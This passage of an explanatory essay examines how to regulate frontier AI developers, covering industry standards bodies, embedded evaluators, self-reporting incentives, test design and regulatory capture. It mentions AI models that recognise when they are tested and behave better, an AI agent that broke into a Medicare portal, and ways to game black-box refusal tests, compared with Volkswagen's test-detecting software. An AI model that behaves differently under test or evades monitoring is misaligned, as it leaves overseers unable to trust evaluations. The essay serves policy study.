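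A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees all of this. Congress created the arrangement in 1938, when it let associations of brokers register with the SEC. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes, and a firm that loses its appeal can go to federal court. Expulsion is a serious threat because a broker outside FINRA usually cannot legally do business. FINRA enforces securities law as well as its own rules, so it did not have to write its standards from scratch.

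In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body that could shut a company out of its trade without any official's approval would be exercising government power without proper authority. An AI standards body with the power to block a release would face the same objection unless Congress put it under an agency's supervision.

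Ramzanali and Lenhart think this undermines the comparison, because AI has no counterpart to securities law or the SEC. They want Congress to create an expert agency for technology. They quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who says that self-regulation can be a small part of a wider regulatory system but cannot replace it.

FINRA may also be a poor model even with the SEC behind it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, and expects an AI version with no agency above it to do worse. FINRA's handling of Allen Stanford, whose firm sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit, supports the criticism. A committee of FINRA's own board found in 2009 that it and its predecessor had missed repeated warnings about him. But the SEC did not stop Stanford until 2009 either,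 though its examiners had suspected him since 1997. The case suggests that industry funding does not make a regulator vigilant, but it is weaker evidence that a government agency would have been quicker.

Hassabis's body would have no statutory authority during its voluntary stage, and the developer whose model was most likely to fail would have the strongest reason not to submit it. A large company might take part to avoid bad publicity, but a developer that sells mainly to other businesses or keeps its best model in-house could ignore the body with few consequences. Coordinating a slowdown would be harder still, because rivals that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Ball notes that even sharing safety information could break it unless a third party handles the information.

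Testing before release can also create a queue. Suppose the body can examine three models at a time and spends 30 days on each, or about 36 a year. If five developers each submit one model a month, it receives 60 a year. After a year 24 models are waiting, and the next one submitted waits eight months. A start-up with enough money for six months would not survive that delay, while a developer with $50 billion in revenue would. The rule would therefore protect the largest companies, which would also be paying for the body, from competition.

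Hassabis's benchmarks are the main answer to this. A start-up that builds a modest model for hospitals would fall below the frontier and never join the queue for testing. Because developers pay for the body, the body could also hire more testers as demand grew. But a start-up would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor. Ball warns that a fixed threshold catches smaller and smaller firms as today's frontier becomes ordinary, which is why Hassabis wants the benchmarks updated regularly.

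Updates to existing models pose a harder problem. Developers adjust some models almost every week, so no reasonable number of testers could keep up if each adjustment counted as a new model. But if no adjustment counts, the version on sale may soon differ from the one that passed testing.

For the tests to be any good, the body would also need to keep some of them secret and replace them often, and to have a board that its funders could not control. A developer that knew the questions in advance could train its model to answer them. FINRA's bylaws require more public members than industry members on its board, and an AI body with only a few paying members would need a rule at least as strict. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised Hassabis's proposal, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI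 regulator was a flawed idea.

### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model for 30 days would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model involved was still in development. The danger also depends on the company's own precautions, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and a tester who sees only the model cannot judge those. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, but its argument fits what OpenAI has disclosed about the summer's incidents.

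On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the conditions they considered necessary in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that evaluators should keep full editorial control, and that developers should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. They also wanted each developer to embed several organisations and let them disagree publicly with one another.

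Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the letter appeared. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this type of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may struggle to meet the letter's condition about other commercial ties.

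In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact some details. Only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest.

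OpenAI had tried a small version in July and August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

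On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo's published terms are the fullest, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. They differ from METR's terms at Anthropic in several ways.

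| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What they can examine | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material that is technically hard to share, risky for security or valuable as intellectual property |
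| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publishing | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer says her team switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo can verify this from the logs, it can report it. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that Apollo's own conclusions are weaker as a result. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over evidence about staff conduct, which is the hardest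 thing for outsiders to observe.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her remarks and similar complaints from one of three safety staff OpenAI had dismissed. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen and the work valuable, but that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The terms do seem to fall short, since an employee would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague.

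METR's review is also narrow in scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it would cover less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR will set its own priorities, but only within a single training run.

Wider access would give evaluators more material than a small team can read. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or left out important details.

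Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could let the arrangements lapse. California's plan would take that option away from large developers, and state regulators would read the passages that the companies now remove before publication.

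## Can a better-informed firm be made to tell the truth?

Whichever approach a government takes, it needs developers to reveal facts that could cost them money or delay a model. It can demand those facts by law, but a firm can give an incomplete answer without anyone noticing. American law requires chemical companies to send the EPA certain studies of toxic substances. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) reports that when the agency offered an amnesty to companies that had held studies back, they handed over 11,000. Some companies said the reporting rules had been unclear. The EPA could hardly have listed those studies in a subpoena, because it did not know which ones existed.

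### Rivals with less to lose

Coglianese and colleagues describe an industry's silence about a hazard as a game between two firms. Each earns 10 if both stay silent. If only one speaks, it earns 8 and the other earns nothing, and if both speak, each earns 6. Neither gains by speaking first, so both stay silent. But if firm B already has a cheap substitute for the hazardous product, a strict rule would hurt its competitor more, and B might earn 11 by speaking alone. B then does better by speaking, whether or not firm A does. Firm A expects this and speaks too, because it then earns 4 instead of nothing.

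Something like this happened in the 1970s, when makers of aerosol sprays jointly opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, propellants that damage the ozone layer. But one of them, S.C. Johnson, announced that it would stop using the chemicals, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small fraction of its sprays.

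Officials can also create such a difference between firms. If speaking alone would earn B only 9, a favour worth 2 is enough to persuade it to speak. The favour has to outweigh any retaliation from the rest of the industry. A former executive of a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after his company cooperated with regulators, competitors tried to hold up some of its new construction. The three scholars therefore want officials to keep some conversations secret. Secrecy makes it harder for the public to tell whether a company gave useful evidence or simply won a concession.

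A frontier developer that already monitors its agents cheaply has the same reason S.C. Johnson had to tell officials how it does so. Rivals are a good source on what is technically possible and what it costs. They know much less about what happened last month on another company's servers, and with so few developers, that company could easily guess which rival had reported it.

A regulator's best source is sometimes what a firm tells other people. In the 1990s David Kessler, who ran the FDA, wanted to prove that tobacco companies controlled the nicotine in cigarettes. His laboratories ran hundreds of tests and found nothing useful. His staff then read the companies' patent applications, in which the companies boasted that they could do this. AI developers also have reasons to emphasize to investors and customers how capable their models are. Officials could compare those claims with the developers'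 safety reports.

### Employees who know what happened

Kessler's staff also tracked down current and former tobacco employees. One confirmed that companies had the technology to make nicotine-free tobacco. According to Coglianese and colleagues, most informants needed little more than a promise of confidentiality and an appeal to civic duty.

An employee can disclose conduct that no document records, such as an instruction to omit a failed test from a report. She can also tell officials which document to ask for. But she risks her job and perhaps her career, while the public gets most of the benefit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore prohibits nuclear companies from punishing employees who report violations. It also bans clauses in employment settlements that stop employees from talking to the commission.

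AI companies have used similar clauses. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. A legal ban on such clauses costs the government almost nothing and requires no technical skill to enforce.

Protecting informants from retaliation at best leaves them no worse off, so some regulators also pay them. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Such rewards do little where fines are small. A 30% share of a $1 million Californian fine would be $300,000, a fifth of the average stock award at OpenAI, while the same share of a $1.5 billion European fine would be $450 million.

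Informants cannot help with facts that nobody in the company has noticed, such as the Medicare breach in June.

### Paying firms to look

Rewarding companies for self-reporting can give them a reason to look for unreported information. When the EPA (1991) announced a one-time programme to collect unreported studies, it noted companies' complaint that very high penalties discouraged them from auditing their old files.

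A hypothetical developer sees a one in five chance that its logs contain an unnoticed breach. The fine is $10 million, or $500,000 if the developer reports the breach itself, and officials would discover the breach one time in ten. If the developer never searches, it expects to pay $200,000. If it searches and reports what it finds, it expects to pay $100,000 plus the cost of the search. It will search only if the search costs less than $100,000, and going through billions of runs may well cost more. Without the lower fine for self-reporting, it would have no financial reason to search, because it would expect to pay less by keeping quiet about a breach than by reporting it.

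The calculation assumes that the company owes the fine whether or not it knew of the breach. If the law punishes only breaches that a company knew about, a company that doesn't know owes nothing, and even a complete waiver gives it no reason to look. A legislature that wants developers to find their own failures therefore has to require them to search, as well as reward them for reporting what they find. It also has to avoid offering amnesties so often that companies wait for the next one.

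Firms must also believe the promise. The tobacco company Liggett released documents about the industry's efforts to hide the dangers of smoking, and expected special treatment in the national settlement that followed. The other companies united against Liggett, and it did not get that treatment. A discount written into law beforehand would be harder for competitors to block.

Penalties for withholding information work best when officials can prove that something is missing. The American drug maker Eli Lilly omitted overseas deaths from its application to sell the arthritis drug Oraflex. The drug had reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the United States by the time the company withdrew it and pleaded guilty. Eli Lilly bore the burden of proof throughout, which gave it a strong reason to submit evidence but also a reason to leave out the most damaging evidence.

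### Letting firms choose their obligations

A regulator can also learn about a firm without asking it, by offering a menu of options from which safe and dangerous firms would choose differently. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed the theory of such menus, most fully in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). In their model, the regulator can see what a firm spends but cannot tell whether high spending is due to a difficult job or lazy management.

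For example, a well-placed electricity company can deliver a service for 80 if its managers work hard and for 100 if they do not, and the managers want at least 12 for the extra effort. A badly placed company cannot deliver it for less than 100. The regulator lets each company choose between a fixed price of 93 and repayment of whatever it spends. The well-placed company takes the fixed price and makes 13, which covers the 12 its managers want. The badly placed company would lose at least 7 at that price, so it chooses repayment. The public pays 93 instead of 100 for the well-placed company's service, and the regulator lets that company keep the other 13 of the 20 it saves so that it will reveal its lower costs.

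Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, offered electricity networks a menu of this general kind in 2004. Ofgem could use consultants' estimates of what each network ought to spend, because networks have long cost records. An AI regulator would have much less evidence for setting the terms.

A regulator could sort AI developers by risk by offering them a choice between two options. For example, a safe developer might have a 1% chance of causing harm, and a risky one a 10% chance. Each knows its own risk, but the regulator cannot tell them apart. Under option A, the developer skips testing but pays 1,000 if harm occurs. Under option B, it pays 40 for testing and owes nothing afterwards.

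| Developer | Expected cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 40 | A |
| Risky | 10% × 1,000 = 100 | 40 | B |
| Risky, but can pay only 300 | 10% × 300 = 30 | 40 | A |
| Risky, but believes its risk is 1% | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 40 | A |

The menu works in the first two rows. The risky developer asks for the test, and the safe one avoids a test that would cost 40 and prevent an expected harm of only 10. The two would choose differently at any testing price between 10 and 100, so the regulator does not need precise figures.

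In the third row, the risky developer cannot pay the full 1,000. It would go bankrupt at 300, so it ignores the other 700 and takes option A. The regulator can fix this by subsidising testing until the price falls to 20, when the risky developer chooses the test again. It could also require every developer that takes option A to deposit 1,000 in advance or buy insurance for that amount. Neither remedy helps much with catastrophes, because no developer could deposit the cost of a pandemic and no insurer could pay it.

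The fourth row is harder to fix. A risky developer that believes it is safe makes the same calculation as one that is safe, so no change in prices can get one to choose the test without the other. The regulator could instead test everyone. If harm costs society 1,000 and testing always prevents it, testing a risky developer gains 60 on average (an expected harm of 100, less the cost of 40), while testing a safe one wastes 30. Testing everyone is worthwhile if more than a third of developers are risky. If harm costs more than 4,000, even safe developers are worth testing. A menu is therefore most useful for moderate harms, where testing safe developers is wasteful.

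The Harvard economist Roland Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, starts from the same problem of hidden costs and motives. He says that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that were better than people at choosing on merit, because the legal risk was not worth it. He proposes giving developers a choice. A developer could open itself fully to a certified auditor in exchange for lighter rules, or keep its secrets and be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for any harm it caused even if it had been careful.

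Fryer's menu sorts developers the opposite way from the menu in the table. If an audit costs a safe developer 5 and a risky one 200, because the auditor finds problems that the risky one must fix, the safe developer chooses the audit. The risky one chooses liability, at an expected cost of 100. This menu handles honest mistakes better, since a risky developer that thinks it is safe also chooses the audit, and the auditor may discover the danger. But a developer that knows it is dangerous and has little money chooses liability, so nobody inspects it. The regulator learns which developers to worry about but has promised not to inspect them. For severe risks, it would need to keep the power to inspect developers that decline the audit.

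### Releasing a model in stages

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which has not yet been peer-reviewed, presents an economic model in which the central problem is honest disagreement about risk. Developers in the model tend to be more optimistic than society. Making them pay for the harm they cause works when everyone agrees on the risk, but an overly optimistic developer expects to pay little and so releases too much.

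In principle, a regulator could charge optimistic developers more. A developer that puts its risk at 1% when the true figure is 10% would take proper care if it faced a payment of 10,000 instead of 1,000. But the regulator would have to know what each developer believes, and if asked, every developer would claim to be a pessimist to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose to limit the number of users instead. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator allows a trial with a limited group, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. An optimistic developer wants as many users as it can get, so it fills the trial whatever its exact beliefs. The scheme also works when a developer could not afford to pay for the harm.

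A larger trial reveals more but exposes more people to risk. In the model, the chance that a trial gives an answer is (*n*/*k*)^*a*, where *n* is the number of users, *k* is the number needed to guarantee an answer, and *a*, which is below one, measures how quickly information arrives. If *k* is 10,000 and *a* is one half, 100 users give a 10% chance of an answer and 2,500 give a 50% chance. The first users add the most information, which is why some trial is nearly always better than none when the regulator can still withdraw the system.

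More than 50 financial regulators already run limited trials of new products. Some developers limit releases voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. A trial produces facts that neither side had, which a menu cannot do. Guerreiro and colleagues stress that a trial is not meant to expose liars.

The result depends on being able to undo a release. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to copy, for example, withdrawal is impossible, so the trial loses its value and the regulator can only permit or forbid the release. The analysis also judges outcomes by the regulator's estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Finally, it assumes that harm grows with the number of users. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal ran on an AI model with no public users, so a limit on users would not have stopped it.

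### What a test from outside can prove

If officials cannot trust what a firm tells them, they can test its product. Often they would have only "black-box" access, so they could see how a model responds but not how it works inside. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematical conditions under which such tests can keep every failing provider out of the market and every compliant one in.

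Singh and colleagues imagine a licence that works like a bet. A provider pays an entry fee, and the better its test results, the more it may earn, up to a maximum. A provider that knows its model is poor expects to lose money, so it stays away. In one experiment, they compared two image classifiers that sort land birds from water birds. The poor one relied on the background, since most water birds in its training pictures were on water. With a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250, the better model's licence reached the maximum, while the poor one's never earned back the fee.

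Such a scheme can perfectly separate good providers from bad ones only if any random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. (Mathematically, the set of failing results must be closed and convex.) Otherwise a provider can combine bad models into a passing service. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse more than 75% of dangerous requests about cyberattacks and more than 75% of those about biology. If one model refuses 100% of the cyberattack requests and 60% of the biology requests, and another does the reverse, both fail. But a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, refuses 80% of each kind and passes.

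A regulator could fail any developer that mixes two models to refuse 80% of both cyber and biology requests, but it would then also reject an honest developer whose single model refuses 80% of both, because the results look identical from outside. It could instead require an average above 80%, which the mixture would fail, but a model that refuses 100% of cyber requests and only 65% of biology requests would then pass. Checklists of separate minimum scores, which regulators often use, typically create this dilemma. Access to the developer's systems would let an inspector see that two models were answering.

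The theorem assumes that the product behaves the same way under test as it does in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

A manufacturer cannot sell a car in the United States until the EPA certifies that the model meets emission limits. Volkswagen therefore had to show that its models complied before it could sell them, and it still deceived regulators from the 2009 model year until 2015. In the standard test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the software cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount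 of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Seven makers of truck engines had already settled US claims in 1998 that their engines polluted more outside the test than during it. The settlement encouraged West Virginia University and others to develop portable equipment for measuring truck exhaust on the road. But the EPA kept certifying passenger cars mainly on laboratory results.

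In 2013 the university's researchers used such equipment on three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. The council hoped to show Europeans that diesels could be clean under America's stricter limits. Both Volkswagens passed in a California government laboratory, but on the road one emitted up to 35 times the limit and the other up to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

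The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical excuses, and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. In August 2015 an employee told California officials about the cheating, against his superiors' instructions, according to American court filings. The company formally confessed on 3 September, after the EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

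Most of the methods for getting information had failed by then. Rivals exposed nothing, and some had reason to keep quiet, since Daimler and Fiat Chrysler later settled American claims over their own diesel software. The employee spoke only when regulators were already close to the truth. The threat to block sales finally produced a confession, which supports the case for binding rules and orders. But officials had held that power all along, and could use it only once the road tests had produced results that Volkswagen could not explain.

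Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, so a rule that relies on test scores may give regulators little information about how those models behave in use.

The researchers in West Virginia measured the same cars in two settings and reported the difference, without finding Volkswagen's software or needing to understand it. Officials could similarly compare an agent's behavior in safety tests with logs of its ordinary work, chosen at random after the work was done, and require the developer to explain any difference. Outsiders can try this with a released model, just as the researchers could with cars that anyone could buy. For a model that never leaves the company, they would need a legal right to the logs or the developer's permission.

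## Does access to officials improve rules or capture them?

A developer can steer officials without telling them anything false, by talking about the problems it has solved and leaving out the ones it has not. Officials who lack expertise may also rely on the developer's engineers to tell them which problems matter most. Reiss would value these conversations for the information they bring, while many critics of the AI industry suspect that they turn regulation to the companies' advantage. Deciding who is right in a particular case requires a definition of capture and evidence of more than a friendly relationship.

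### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard for accusations of capture. Under it, anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately did something that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

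The account of the public interest must be open to refutation by evidence or argument. "Developers should run every safety test that prevents more harm than it costs" meets this standard because people can estimate the harm and the cost, but "Regulators should be tough" does not. A company's gain from a rule is also not enough to show capture. A duty to store agents' logs would enrich companies that sell data storage, even if none of them had ever met an official.

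Carpenter and Moss think scholars have often accepted much weaker evidence than their standard requires. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator. He expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market until its abolition, probably the closest case to meeting their standard. Even there, they find industry's role hard to prove.

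They accept that such a high standard will miss some real capture. It may miss more in frontier AI, where the developer holds the documents that would reveal its intentions and officials may not realise that a technical concession mattered.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a testing rule costs society 30 and would prevent harm worth 100. If lobbying weakens the rule until it prevents harm worth only 50, the public still gains 20 and should keep the rule while trying to repair it. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If the rule ends up preventing harm worth only 20, the public loses 10 and would be better off repealing or replacing it. They call this strong capture.

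Economists traditionally worried that established firms would obtain rules to keep out competitors. Some critics of AI licensing accuse the largest developers of doing this. But an industry can also capture a regulator to weaken rules or their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. One of their examples is from the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders. Repealing the remaining rules would not remedy this kind of capture, because it would give the industry the weaker regulation it sought.

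### Rewards, shared outlook and control of information

The most familiar way to capture officials is to reward them, with campaign donations for a politician or the prospect of a well-paid job for a regulator. Companies can also use threats, such as warning an agency that they will sue. Donations and job moves at least leave records that outsiders can check.

A shared outlook between officials and the companies they regulate leaves less evidence. The Federal Reserve tries to prevent it by rotating its supervisors. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and it can also arise when officials admire or resemble the people they regulate. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, it is capture only if companies deliberately cultivated the outlook for their own benefit and it harmed the public. It is difficult to tell an official who has learned that a rule is unworkable from one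 who has absorbed the industry's prejudice against it, since both will make the same arguments.

Companies can also control what officials know. In *Holding Tight to the Reigns in Harnessing Industry Influence*, a reply to Tai, Wagner (2016) warned that industry can overwhelm an agency with technical material. If a company submits 10,000 pages and the agency's two specialists can each check 50 pages a day, they need 100 working days. An agency with a deadline may accept the company's own summary instead. American courts can also overturn a rule if the agency has not answered a serious objection, so officials may find it safer to concede a point they cannot check.

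Cost estimates in particular have a poor record. Wagner cites a study that found the initial estimate was at least double the actual cost for eleven of twelve regulatory initiatives. Estimates for a 1974 American workplace limit on vinyl chloride, a chemical used in plastics, exceeded $1 billion, but a later survey put the cost at $228 million to $278 million. Some of these errors may have been honest, because firms often find cheaper methods once they have to comply. Even so, an official who believed the first figure would have had reason to weaken the rule.

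Wagner also doubts that a strict opening draft will produce as much research as Tai expects. Instead of funding research, a company may lobby Congress or sue. It may also withhold a study that would help its case with the regulator, because injured people could use the same study against it in court. For example, a developer could argue against an expensive safeguard by showing that its existing monitor catches 95% of its agents' dangerous actions, but it would then have to admit that it knew the monitor missed the other 5%.

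### A health-data rule that industry helped write

The most detailed case for access comes from American health care. In 1996 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to set security standards for electronic patient records and to "rely on the recommendations" of an existing advisory body, the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics. *Enlightened Regulatory Capture* (Thaw, 2014) argues that this gave private interests control of the rule, and that the public benefited.

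Most of the committee's 18 members came from private health organisations. A subcommittee of four industry members and three independent experts, mostly university academics, handled the security rule. The subcommittee started work in January 1997 and later dealt with much of the technical detail in about 2,350 public comments. The department issued the final rule in February 2003. It was management-based, so each hospital or insurer wrote its own security plan.

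The industry members could have outvoted the experts to protect their employers, but Thaw concludes from the transcripts that they did not try. The acting chairman, for example, said that the rules would rightly impose constraints on industry. People tend to make public-spirited remarks at public meetings, so the members' incentives are better evidence than what they said. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors exchange patient records, and one careless partner can expose data that everyone else has protected. A careful insurer therefore gains from a strict rule that binds its partners, even if it has to pay to comply.

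Thaw thinks five conditions made the arrangement work. The law required the department to rely on the committee's advice, so members knew their work would count. They expected their industry to suffer if they failed, partly because the states would write conflicting rules. The committee decided by majority vote. It included experts industry could not easily pressure, because most had permanent university posts. And membership was an honour, which gave people a reason to serve other than promoting their employers' interests.

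The voting rule may matter more than the number of industry seats. In negotiated rulemaking, an American procedure in which an agency bargains with interested groups over a draft, every participant usually has to agree. Suppose all three experts on a seven-member panel support a strict safeguard, and each of the four industry members has a 30% chance of supporting it. If the industry members decide separately, the safeguard has about a 76% chance of passing by majority vote, but less than a 1% chance if everyone must agree. If they all vote the same way, its chance is 30% under either rule.

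| | Majority vote | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Industry members decide separately | 76% | Less than 1% |
| Industry members vote as a bloc | 30% | 30% |

Under majority voting, the experts need to persuade only one industry member. But a bloc of four could also pass a weak rule over the experts' objections. Thaw expects that the experts' public dissent would then give the department legal grounds to reject the advice.

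### Where the fourfold figure comes from

Thaw claims that the rule made health organisations nearly four times as effective at preventing data breaches as industries subject only to notification laws, which require organisations to tell people whose data they lose. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014) bases this figure on 2,107 American breach reports from 2000 to 2010, taken from a public database that relied on volunteers. Thaw compared health care and finance, which already had security rules when notification laws spread, with sectors that had none.

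Thaw assumed that by about mid-2008 all organisations were reporting breaches as required. He then fitted one straight line to the reports from health care and finance, and another to those from the other sectors, up to the end of 2010. The first line fell by about 0.15 reports per period and the second by about 0.59, nearly four times as fast.

Reported breaches fell more slowly in the sectors with security rules. Thaw interprets this as a success, arguing that those organisations had already fixed many of their weaknesses and had less room to improve. That is possible, but they may simply have been slower to improve. The rate of decline alone does not show how secure they were at the start.

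The groups also differed in size. The sectors without earlier rules accounted for 1,297 of the reports, and health care and finance for 810. If that ratio held after 2008, the same percentage fall in both groups would have made the first group's line about 1.6 times as steep. The fall in health care and finance was also small enough that chance alone would produce one like it about one time in eight. Thaw acknowledges that the ratio between the slopes depends on the starting date, although the line for health care and finance was always flatter.

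Even a reliable ratio would not show that the advisory committee helped, because the comparison tests whether security rules and notification laws together work better than notification laws alone. Finance also supplied 354 of the 810 reports, and its security rules did not come from the committee. To judge the committee, Thaw would have needed a similar rule that officials wrote without it.

Later research casts doubt on another of Thaw's assumptions, that notification laws gave organisations a strong reason to prevent breaches. *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024) describes a study covering 2005 to 2019 that found no evidence that these laws reduced the number of breaches. If they did not, something else may have caused the decline that Thaw measured.

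Interviews with nine heads of information security in 2008 and 2009 offer more direct support for involving industry. Those in health care accepted their security rules more readily than those in other sectors, and described good experiences working with the committee. This fits Reiss's argument that firms comply more willingly with rules they helped to write, though it does not show that the rule was strict enough.

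The interviews also show what legislators can miss. State notification laws generally exempted encrypted data, and one health organisation responded by quickly encrypting 40,000 laptops. A security chief complained that spending had shifted from defences against increasingly sophisticated network attacks to encryption. Specialists might have warned legislators about this before the laws passed.

Frontier AI meets some of Thaw's conditions better than others. Developers also dislike conflicting state laws, and a disaster at one company would bring suspicion on all of them. But they do not routinely entrust their most sensitive data to one another as hospitals and insurers do, so a careful developer has less to gain from a rival's good security. Independent experts may also be harder to find. A tenured professor cannot easily lose her salary, but she may still need a developer's money, computing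 power or permission to study its models.

### What companies buy from lobbyists

The health committee met in public, but most lobbying happens in private. Researchers can still learn something about it from whether companies pay lobbyists mainly for expertise or for connections. Officials may benefit from hearing lobbyists who mainly supply expertise, but if lobbyists mainly supply connections, well-connected companies get more of officials' attention regardless of the quality of their evidence.

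Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi's *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014) tried to separate the value of lobbyists' expertise from the value of their connections, using American federal lobbying records. If a senator moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy should keep working on health, while one who sells access to that senator should start working on defence. When members of Congress changed committees, lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they were connected to. The paper also identified a group of experts whom even politicians from the opposing party consulted, so expertise had some value, but connections brought higher pay more consistently.

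*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) estimated what a connection to a senator is worth. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator generated 24% less revenue when that senator left office. A lobbyist bringing in $500,000 a year would lose $120,000, although she knew just as much about policy as before.

Neither result shows that laws became worse. Busy politicians have to decide whom to trust, and sound information may reach them through personal connections. Both studies also concern Congress, and personal connections may matter less to engineers at a safety agency. But the results weaken the inference Tai drew from the large number of meetings at the derivatives regulator. If companies often pay for connections, frequent meetings do not show that officials are learning much.

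### Evidence from AI policy

Research on AI has mostly identified how companies try to influence policy, without measuring whether they succeed. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

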